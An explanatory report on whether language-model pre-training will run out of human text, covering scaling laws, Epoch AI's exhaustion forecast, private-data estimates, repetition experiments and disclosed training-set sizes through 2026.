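# Video, audio and images as pre-training data: how much they can add to text, and how much transcripts have added already

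## What pre-training needs, and what it means to run out of data

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The first and largest stage of its training is pre-training, in which it learns to predict an enormous body of existing text, most of it from the web. The supply of human-written text is limited, and successive models have used more and more of it. Most of the world's recorded video, audio and images have never been used in training. Whether these recordings could make up for a shortage of text depends partly on how pre-training uses data and how much data a model of a given size needs.

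### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A neural network works on numbers, so software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Developers usually build the list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new entry until the list reaches a chosen length. Common words end up as one token and long ones as several. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models has a list of 128,000 entries, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averages about 4.57 bytes of English text per token. A token is about 0.8 of a word, the figure that *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses to forecast when text will run short. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, part of its Gemini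 documentation, gives 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens.

At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in the list. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and zero for 100%. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training makes small changes to the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to lower this average. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers usually measure loss and perplexity on held-out text, which they keep out of training, because a network can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it.

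### Why more compute calls for more data

A developer with a fixed budget of compute can spend it on a bigger model or on more data. The budget is a number of FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and it is approximately

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the 6. To predict a token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter per token.

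The best way to split the budget between model size and data has to be found by experiment. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. A thousandfold increase in compute then needs about 32 times as much text. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had wrongly concluded that nearly all extra compute should go into size, with data growing only as C^0.27. By that estimate, the same increase needs only six or seven times as much text, and text would hardly be a constraint. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. Kaplan's team had kept one schedule for all runs, which made the results for smaller amounts of data look worse than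 they should.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their result directly. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, against Gopher's 7.75. They warned that some of the test text might have been in the larger training set, so they put more weight on tests where this was less of a concern. On one of these, a broad exam of academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

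The formula behind these results splits the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The term with N is the penalty for limited model size, and the term with D is the penalty for limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* after finding that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their values (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085, β = 0.366), the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which roughly 0.08 is due to its size and 0.08 to its data.

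Suppose the developer now has a hundred times the compute. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens lowers the loss to 1.886. If all of the compute goes into size and the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is 1.909, and even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.892. The supply of text is a concern because, past a certain point, more compute barely lowers the loss without new data. Differences this small can matter. By the same formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03, and Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on the exam.

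### The 20-token rule and a worked example

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio has become the standard rule for compute-optimal training, which splits a compute budget between parameters and tokens to give the lowest loss. One of the three methods in the original paper implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that a faulty fit caused this, and that the corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods.

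The rule makes it possible to go straight from compute to data. If D = 20N, then N = D/20. Putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Twenty times that, divided by six, is about 1.7 × 10²⁹, and the square root is about 4 × 10¹⁴, or 400 trillion tokens. The matching model would have some 20 trillion parameters. For scale, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, put the compute of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2024 judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ would likely be feasible by 2030. The rule gives the following needs (for GPT-4, what the rule would prescribe, which may not be what OpenAI used):

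| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| A run with GPT-4's compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Worked example | 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Feasible by 2030, according to Epoch AI | 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is the smaller source of uncertainty in the 400 trillion figure, because the figure depends only on the ratio's square root. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ratio as an empirical calibration, anchored on real training runs, and it does vary. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models with tokens of different lengths and found that the best ratio is steady when measured in bytes, at about 60 per parameter, but not when measured in tokens. With an ordinary tokenizer, 60 bytes is 13 tokens, and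 the example then needs about 330 trillion tokens.

Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often overtrain them, which means using more data than is compute-optimal for their size. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Developers overtrain the largest models less because it is expensive at that scale. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters a reasonable guess, which multiplies the data needed for a given amount of compute by √5, to about 900 trillion tokens in the example.

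The exponent matters more, because the example uses some 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and over that distance a small change in the growth rate of data makes a large difference to the answer. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best amount of text grows only as compute to the power of about 0.35 for its mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Scaling up from Chinchilla with that exponent gives about 75 trillion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) also trained mixture-of-experts models and found an exponent of about 0.66, which would give well over two quadrillion tokens, though that exponent is for a mixture of text and images. For dense models it found 0.47, close to the even split. The standard rule therefore gives 400 trillion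 tokens, but the right number for a particular design could be several times lower or higher.

### How images, sound and video become tokens

The network turns each text token into a vector, a row of numbers of fixed length. It can also take in anything else that can be converted into a sequence of such vectors. The simplest way to convert an image is to cut it into square patches. Shukor and colleagues shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a single layer converts the pixels of each patch into a vector of the right length. Other designs first pass the image through a vision encoder, a separate network that has already learned to represent images. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision encoder by default and treats video as a series of still images, one for each second.

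*Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to turn sound into tokens. An encoder converts each short slice of the waveform into a vector. A quantizer then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called the codebook, and that entry's number is the token. Many systems use several codebooks in sequence, each encoding the error left by the one before, so one slice yields several tokens.

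Discrete tokens like these allow the same next-token prediction as text, but continuous image vectors need a different training task. Tong and colleagues add noise to a picture and train the network to predict the change that would restore the clean version, scoring it by squared error. This image loss is in different units from text loss, so comparisons of what different data contribute to language have to use the loss on text.

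Token counts also aren't comparable across media. According to Google, Gemini uses 258 tokens for a small image, 32 for a second of audio and 263 for a second of video, so a one-minute video comes to almost 16,000 tokens. These numbers are engineering choices. Among the audio tokenizers that Mousavi and colleagues list, some divide a second of sound into 12.5 slices and many others into 50 or 75. The same minute of speech can therefore take 750 tokens or 4,500 with a single codebook, and more codebooks raise the count. This makes the number of raw video tokens a poor guide to how much text the video could replace.

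### Attaching vision, or training on everything from the start

Developers can bring images into a language model in two quite different ways. The common one, which Wu and colleagues call the dominant approach, begins with a finished language model. The developer connects a vision encoder to it through a small adapter and continues training on images with text. This is cheap, since both parts exist already. The other way is native multimodal pre-training: one model learns from text, images and perhaps other data together, from its first step. *More Than Seeing* (2026) names Chameleon, Transfusion and Emu3.5 as examples. (Many papers say "late fusion" for the common approach. Strictly, late fusion describes the wiring, a separate encoder that feeds a language model, and Shukor and colleagues also train models with that wiring from scratch.)

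The difference matters to a forecaster because the two kinds of model provide different evidence. A model with vision attached learned language from text before it saw any images, so its writing ability doesn't show whether images could have replaced some of that text. Tong and colleagues say that most current work mixes up the knowledge already in the language model with what multimodal training adds. Finding out what images do for language requires training models from scratch with and without images and comparing them.

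### Three claims about running out

People who warn that AI is running out of data can mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another.

They may mean that developers have used up the stock of text, which is all the text that exists and could in principle be collected. This happens when one training run uses about as many tokens as the stock contains. Villalobos and colleagues forecast when that will happen.

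They may mean that extra text no longer improves models. The formula above contradicts this: the data penalty shrinks with each new token but never reaches zero, so fresh text of the same quality always helps a little. The gains do get smaller, though, and are easy to mistake for none. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the exponents are small for language models, so even multiplying compute by a large factor lowers the loss only modestly. The formula also doesn't cover the case where the remaining text is worse than what came before. Text could therefore run out while more would still help, which would be a real shortage, or it could stop helping before it runs out, which would make the leftover text useless.

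Or they may mean that progress will stop. That is a much stronger claim, and Villalobos and colleagues explicitly decline to make it on the basis of their forecast. They list several ways around a shortage: text that models generate themselves, other kinds of data, text that is not public, and methods that learn more from the same data. Training may also reach some other limit before it runs out of data. Epoch AI examined four possible limits on the growth of training (electric power, chips, data and the time signals take to pass through a large network) and expected power to be the tightest. Tong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that because good text is nearly exhausted, the way forward requires modeling the visual world. Their conclusion also depends on the other ways around a shortage falling short and on visual data being able to do what text does.

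### What a forecaster has to estimate

The second of those premises comes down to three quantities.

One is the number of tokens of usable human writing that developers have not yet trained on. This number determines how large the gap is and when it begins.

How much a recording can add to pre-training depends partly on how much of its value the transcript already keeps. A transcript is text that a person or a speech recognition program produces from a recording, and it can go into pre-training like any other text. If a lecture's transcript keeps nearly everything that would help a language model, developers who have already transcribed the lecture will gain little more from the recording. They still have much to gain if most of the value is in what the lecturer draws on the board. Anyone who counts both the transcript and the full recording as new data counts the same words twice.

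The substitution rate is the number of text tokens that one non-text token can replace without changing text loss. Researchers can measure it by training a model on a fixed amount of text plus some images, then estimating how much extra text would have produced the same loss without the images. At a rate of 0.1, filling a gap of 100 trillion text tokens would take a quadrillion image or video tokens, and under C = 6ND each of them takes as much compute as a text token. The rate can also be zero, or negative if the images make the model learn less from the text.

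## Estimating how much human text exists and when it will all be used

The best-known forecast of when text will run out comes from Epoch AI, which published it in 2022 and rebuilt it in 2024. It compares the stock of public text, adjusted for quality, with the number of tokens that the largest training run uses in a given year. The number of tokens used has grown much faster than the stock. The 2024 version projects that the two will meet between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, repeats this range.

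### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web, the pages that a search engine has catalogued. They inferred the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They measured how often 100 words, from common to rare, occur in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and then checked how many results Google reported for each. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Individual words give noisy estimates, and the median over all 100 was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

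The other two inputs are less contentious. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure of 510 trillion tokens is the median result of a simulation by Villalobos and colleagues that draws each input from a range. The 95% interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

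Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the page count. The team used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as Google's website does for the same words. The method also assumes that words are as frequent in Google's index as in RefinedWeb. The share of the web that is in English is uncertain too. It is about 45% in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers start from, but one observatory of online languages estimates 20%. If the lower figure is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as the estimate.

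Common Crawl, which developers can download, has about 75 billion distinct web addresses and some 130 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including what search engines can't reach, has 3,100 trillion tokens. They take the amount of text that internet users produce in a year, scale it by the number of users in each year of the internet's history, and add up the results.

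The stock also grows, though slowly. The size of Google's index has fluctuated around a stable average for a decade, even though the number of internet users rises by nearly 2% a year. Dead links may explain this, since most studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Google may also be keeping its index at a fixed size, or Google and Common Crawl may cover the newer parts of the web poorly. The 2024 model allows for growth of 0 to 10% a year.

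### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is junk or duplicated text, and developers discard most of it before training. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10 to 40% remains after filtering. Consistent with that range, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* notes that filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset of English web pages, removed about 85% of the original tokens.

A second adjustment raises the total. Experiments have shown that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this repetition multiplies the effective supply of usable text by two to five.

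With middling values for both adjustments, a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is good text, or about 100 trillion, and three passes over it make 300 trillion. This is the published estimate of the effective stock, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Uncertainty in the two adjustments is enough to span that interval, even with the page count held fixed. The stock is about 100 trillion tokens if 10% of the text is good and repetition doubles it, and about 1,000 trillion if 40% is good and repetition multiplies it by five.

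The same project also produced a figure of 400 trillion tokens. The 300 trillion is the stock in 2024, and the 400 trillion is the projected stock in 2028, when the largest training run is expected to use as many tokens as the stock contains. Growth probably accounts for the difference, since 300 trillion tokens growing at 7% a year become 393 trillion in four years. The larger figure also matches the worked example in the previous section, which uses 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the compute that the team expects a training run to reach in 2028.

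Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) provides a rough check on the figure of 100 trillion tokens of good text, before repetition. It goes through the world's text source by source and estimates that all high-quality web text, in every language, comes to 60 to 160 trillion tokens. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the author scaled up from FineWeb by guessing how much Common Crawl misses, and called the reasoning extremely crude. The count is more useful for showing how little text lies outside the web. All the distinct books in the world come to about 21 trillion tokens, US federal court filings to 2.7 trillion, and all academic articles to about one trillion.

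Neither count accounts for whether a developer has permission to use the text. Epoch AI expects copyright to reduce the quality of the available text more than its volume, because the owners of books and newspapers can afford to sue, while most people who write on the web can't easily prove that a model trained on their words.

### When demand catches up

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as any developer was known to have used. Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, growing from 15 to 400 trillion tokens, or about 27-fold, would take 3.75 years, until the start of 2028.

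Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, as it had been doing, and developers split it evenly between model size and data, data use doubles each year. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 400 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2029. The 80% interval for the combined forecast is 2026 to 2032.

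Both projections assume a particular split of compute between model size and training data, which may not hold. Overtraining by a factor of five raises data use about 2.2-fold, nearly a year's growth in demand, so the median date for using up the text moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 raises data use tenfold and moves the date to 2025.

To judge how heavily developers would overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed amount of compute between training a model and running it for customers, who buy more when the model is better or cheaper. Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run, so it is more profitable when customers respond more strongly to price. The most profitable policy ranges from hardly any overtraining to a factor of about 100, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. Nobody has measured these responses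 well, so the exercise mainly shows that heavy overtraining could make business sense. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was already overtrained about elevenfold.

Once developers have used all the available text, they could still improve models by keeping the data at 300 trillion tokens and making the models bigger, a strategy known as undertraining. By the loss formula from the previous section, this can improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited data, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with undertraining, progress would continue at a slowing pace for another three to six years before a plateau.

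### Messages, email and closed platforms

A great deal of human writing never reaches a search engine. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the closed part of the web from a few large platforms. Facebook has about three billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month, and over ten years this adds up to roughly 100 trillion tokens. They then divided by Facebook's share of web traffic, 3.6%, to get an estimate for all platforms, and did the same for three others:

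| Platform | Text on the platform (tokens) | Share of web traffic | Implied total for all platforms (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 trillion | 3.6% | 3,000 trillion |
| Instagram | 8 trillion | 1.5% | 580 trillion |
| Twitter | 17 trillion | 1.3% | 1,370 trillion |
| Reddit | 0.6 trillion | 0.44% | 140 trillion |

The geometric mean of the estimates is 760 trillion, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Traffic is a poor guide to how much people write, and the team claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The team checked the method against Reddit, which is public.

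Private messages are a pool of about the same size. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens by multiplying by 0.8 words per token, but they should have divided, which gives about seven. Correcting this raises their total from 165 trillion tokens a year to roughly 260 trillion. At either rate, the accumulated stock passes a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens within several years, if the companies have kept the messages. For email, they assume that one message in ten is unique and 50 words long, which gives about 625 trillion tokens a year.

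Educating Silicon uses different assumptions, such as three years of stored messages and five years of stored email, and estimates 650 trillion tokens of messages and 1,200 trillion of email. It also estimates 140 trillion tokens of Facebook posts, based on the number of searchable posts that Facebook reported in 2015. The two sources therefore agree on the order of magnitude.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms, messages and a generous estimate of the indexed web add up to about three quadrillion tokens, with about a quadrillion in each. Including the private text therefore triples the stock, but they find that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because data use grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, it triples in 1.6 years, and if it grows 2.4-fold a year, it triples in 15 months.

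Even that assumes that one developer could have all of the text and that it is as useful as web text. Villalobos and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Chat and social media posts are probably of lower quality than web pages, and they sit on platforms whose owners compete, so a single owner would gain far less than the total. If Meta trained on everything people have written on Facebook, those 100 trillion tokens would add a fifth to the text available from the indexed web, enough to cover about ten weeks of growth in demand.

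Privacy is the strongest reason to leave private text out of the forecast. People wrote these messages for friends, family or colleagues, and a model can reproduce passages from its training data. Villalobos and colleagues call training on them a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges, and think the risks may outweigh the benefits. Educating Silicon considers the data off limits to responsible companies. It accepts that some technique might let a model learn from private text without revealing it, but argues that a mistake would be too damaging for a large company to try. Meta reportedly used no user data to build Llama 3, although Mark Zuckerberg had boasted that the company's collection was larger than Common Crawl. Intelligence agencies and criminals might be more willing to train on private text.

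### The 2022 forecast and the meaning of quality

The first version of the forecast gave a much earlier date. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024. For low-quality text, the medians were eight and sixteen years later, in 2032 and 2040, depending on how they projected demand.

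They had no direct measure of quality, so they looked at what went into the training sets of leading models. About half was text scraped from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much digitized text existed in books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would continue to make up 30 to 50% of any good dataset. This gave a stock of about 9 trillion words. The assumed share kept the estimate low. If books, papers and code must make up at least 30% of a dataset, web text can make up at most 70%, so the limited supply of those sources also limits how much web text can be counted.

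Demand grew about as expected. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are some 12 trillion words, so by April 2024 at least one training set had passed the 9 trillion words once estimated to be the world's entire stock of high-quality text. Meta had not run out because good text was not limited to the mix of sources that estimate assumed. In 2023, the RefinedWeb paper had reported that carefully filtered web text alone could beat curated collections. Villalobos and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes bring the old estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, most of the way to the new figure of 300 trillion. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock 30 times as large lasts just under four years longer, which matches the shift in the projected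 exhaustion date from 2024 to 2028.

In April 2024, the AI Index made headlines by warning that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of that year (Quach, 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*). The warning relied on earlier projections by Epoch AI, which had since given up that date. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Quach that there would still be enough public data in five or six years, because the group had become less sure that training only on high-quality text mattered.

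The 2022 paper described it as unrealistic to assume that current trends would continue without major innovations in data efficiency. In a poll of colleagues at Epoch AI, the average answer was a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040. But the paper's interval for when high-quality text would run out, roughly 2023 to 2026, covered only the uncertainty within its definition of quality. It left out the chance that the definition was wrong, which turned out to be the larger error. The 2024 interval has the same weakness, because it treats every token that passes the filter as good and every discarded token as worthless. Text varies gradually in quality, and a developer who is short of it can loosen the filter.

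### Which inputs move the date

The years until the stock is used up are approximately

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g/1.07)

where S is the effective stock today, D is the largest training set today, g is the yearly growth factor of training sets, and 1.07 stands for a stock that itself grows by 7% a year, the rate that Sevilla gave for data on the internet. With D at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, the formula gives these dates:

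| Effective stock in 2024 | Data use grows 2-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 2031 | 2029 | 2028 |

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* has the fastest rate, 2.7-fold, which is the updated historical trend. It still estimates the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that training runs could use all of it before 2030.

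The date when all the text will have been used depends on the logarithm of the stock, so even large errors in the stock have modest effects. Doubling the stock delays the date by ten months. The interval for the raw size of the indexed web spans a factor of 16, a difference of about three and a half years in the date. The share of text that survives filtering, estimated at 10 to 40%, shifts the date by nearly two years across its range, and the value of repetition shifts it by about one. Page length and token size have little effect. Of these inputs, developers can choose only the filtering share, and the history of the forecast suggests that the share's real range is wider than 10 to 40%.

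The growth of demand affects when the text runs out mainly if the stock is large, because a small stock will be used up soon at any rate of growth. Even with a stock of 1,000 trillion tokens, training sets would reach the limit in 2029 if they kept growing at their historical rate, so a date as late as 2032 requires slower growth. Epoch AI says growth might slow because developers are putting more of their compute into reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and generates most of the text itself. By Epoch AI's account, the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-generated data and produced trillions.

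## Checking the exhaustion forecast against what has been trained since

The forecast's median date is 2028, so nobody can check the date yet, but its assumption about demand is easier to test. At the assumed growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the largest training set would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens to about 140 trillion by November 2026. The largest training set in the best-known disclosures is about 40 trillion tokens.

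### Training sets disclosed since Llama 3

Developers that let anyone download their models usually publish the number of training tokens. Among the newest reports, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 and 33 trillion tokens for its two models, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion. The table's last column shows how large a training set would have been in the same month if it had grown 2.4-fold a year from the size of Llama 3's.

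| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens | Tokens on the 2.4-fold trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 22 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images and video | 36 trillion |
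| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 45 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 33 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Beam | Reflection AI | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 144 trillion |

The largest disclosed training sets kept up with the trend for one year. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3, which matches the trend's annual growth rate. Fourteen months after Qwen3, the trend implied 100 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on a third of that. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, growth averaged about 1.4-fold a year.

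If 33 trillion tokens was the largest training set in mid-2026, the text will last longer than forecast. Assuming an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2024, the formula in the previous section implies that developers would use it all in 2029 if growth returned to 2.4-fold a year. At 1.4-fold a year, the stock would last until 2034, two years after the published interval ends.

The counts overstate how much distinct human text went into a model. A token used four times in training counts four times. Alibaba's total for Qwen3 includes trillions of tokens that its own models generated or extracted from PDF files, and Meta's figure for Llama 4 Scout includes images and video as well as text.

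A bigger problem is that the forecast is about the largest training run anywhere, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no token counts for their leading models. The most useful clue is a compute figure that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave on 4 December 2026. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. Anthropic was arguing at the time that laws shouldn't rely on training compute to identify powerful models, a case the disclosure supported. If compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, as the forecast's second projection assumes, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026.

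Low compute doesn't necessarily mean little data, though. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 18 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token, on about 670 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 106 trillion tokens, almost exactly what the trend gives for mid-2026. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore compatible both with training sets that have hardly grown since 2024 and with training sets that have grown as fast as Villalobos and colleagues expected.

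### How far repetition stretches the text

The forecast's allowance for repetition, a factor of two to five, rests mainly on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2023. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of text and the number of passes through it. In one comparison, they trained two models of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each, one using only fresh text and the other repeating 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss on held-out text was just 0.5% higher.

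To generalize from such runs, Muennighoff's team fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. Four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6. No amount of repetition can make the text worth more than 16.4 times its size. Reaching the upper end of the forecast's range, a factor of five, takes between five and six epochs.

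In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that more repetition eventually does harm, whereas this formula predicts that it always helps a little. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. With ordinary settings, a model of 300 million parameters improved with more epochs at first, then got worse as it overfitted, matching its training text more closely but predicting new text less well. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's team had seen runs like these and left most of them out when fitting the formula.

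The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages memorization. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions, and 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. The best loss with ordinary settings was 3.75.

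Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked even better. Kim and colleagues estimate that with infinitely many, infinitely large models, the loss would fall to 3.17, which ordinary settings would need 5.17 times as much text to match. This figure depends on extrapolating twice, first in the number of models and then in their size. The best group the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary settings with 3.75 times as much text. The baseline already used the best number of epochs, so both gains are in addition to any gain from repeating the text.

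A fivefold gain in the forecast's effective stock would postpone the date by about two years if data use grows 2.4-fold a year. However, the experiments were far smaller than the forecast's scale. The team repeated them with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, but 300 trillion is nearly 200,000 times that. The method also takes far more compute than usual. By C = 6ND, training the five large models for 16 epochs each took about 10,000 times the compute that the 20-token rule assigns to 200 million tokens. A company already spending most of its compute on one run couldn't do anything similar. It could at least reduce the compute needed to run the final model. The team had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a single model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the improvement.

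Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned from ordinary text. They trained eight copies for several epochs on 4 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical text. Together, the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained on the whole collection of 73 billion tokens. The comparison favors repetition, because the smaller runs had been tuned, while the larger one used another team's settings. Using smaller batches of text at each step had alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

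### What developers and researchers have claimed

The public argument about a data limit began in earnest in late 2024, when Bloomberg and The Information reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were disappointed with their latest large training runs. According to The Information, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) presents both these reports and a rebuttal from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic's unreleased large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had performed as well as its size predicted, and that Anthropic was using it to produce training data for a cheaper model instead of selling it.

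The best-known phrase came that December, when Ilya Sutskever said in a talk at NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel and predicted that pre-training in its existing form would end because there is only one internet. He gave no measurement of how much text was left. Sutskever knew the subject first-hand, having been OpenAI's chief scientist while it built the GPT models. But he had also co-founded a start-up that year, Safe Superintelligence, which had far less compute than OpenAI or Google and stood to gain if investors believed that scaling up the old method was no longer enough.

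GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support the pessimists, and GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) gives two explanations, a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. Neither involves a lack of text. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them, when the company also needed GPUs for customers and experiments. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead", though he was defending a line of research that he had helped to lead.

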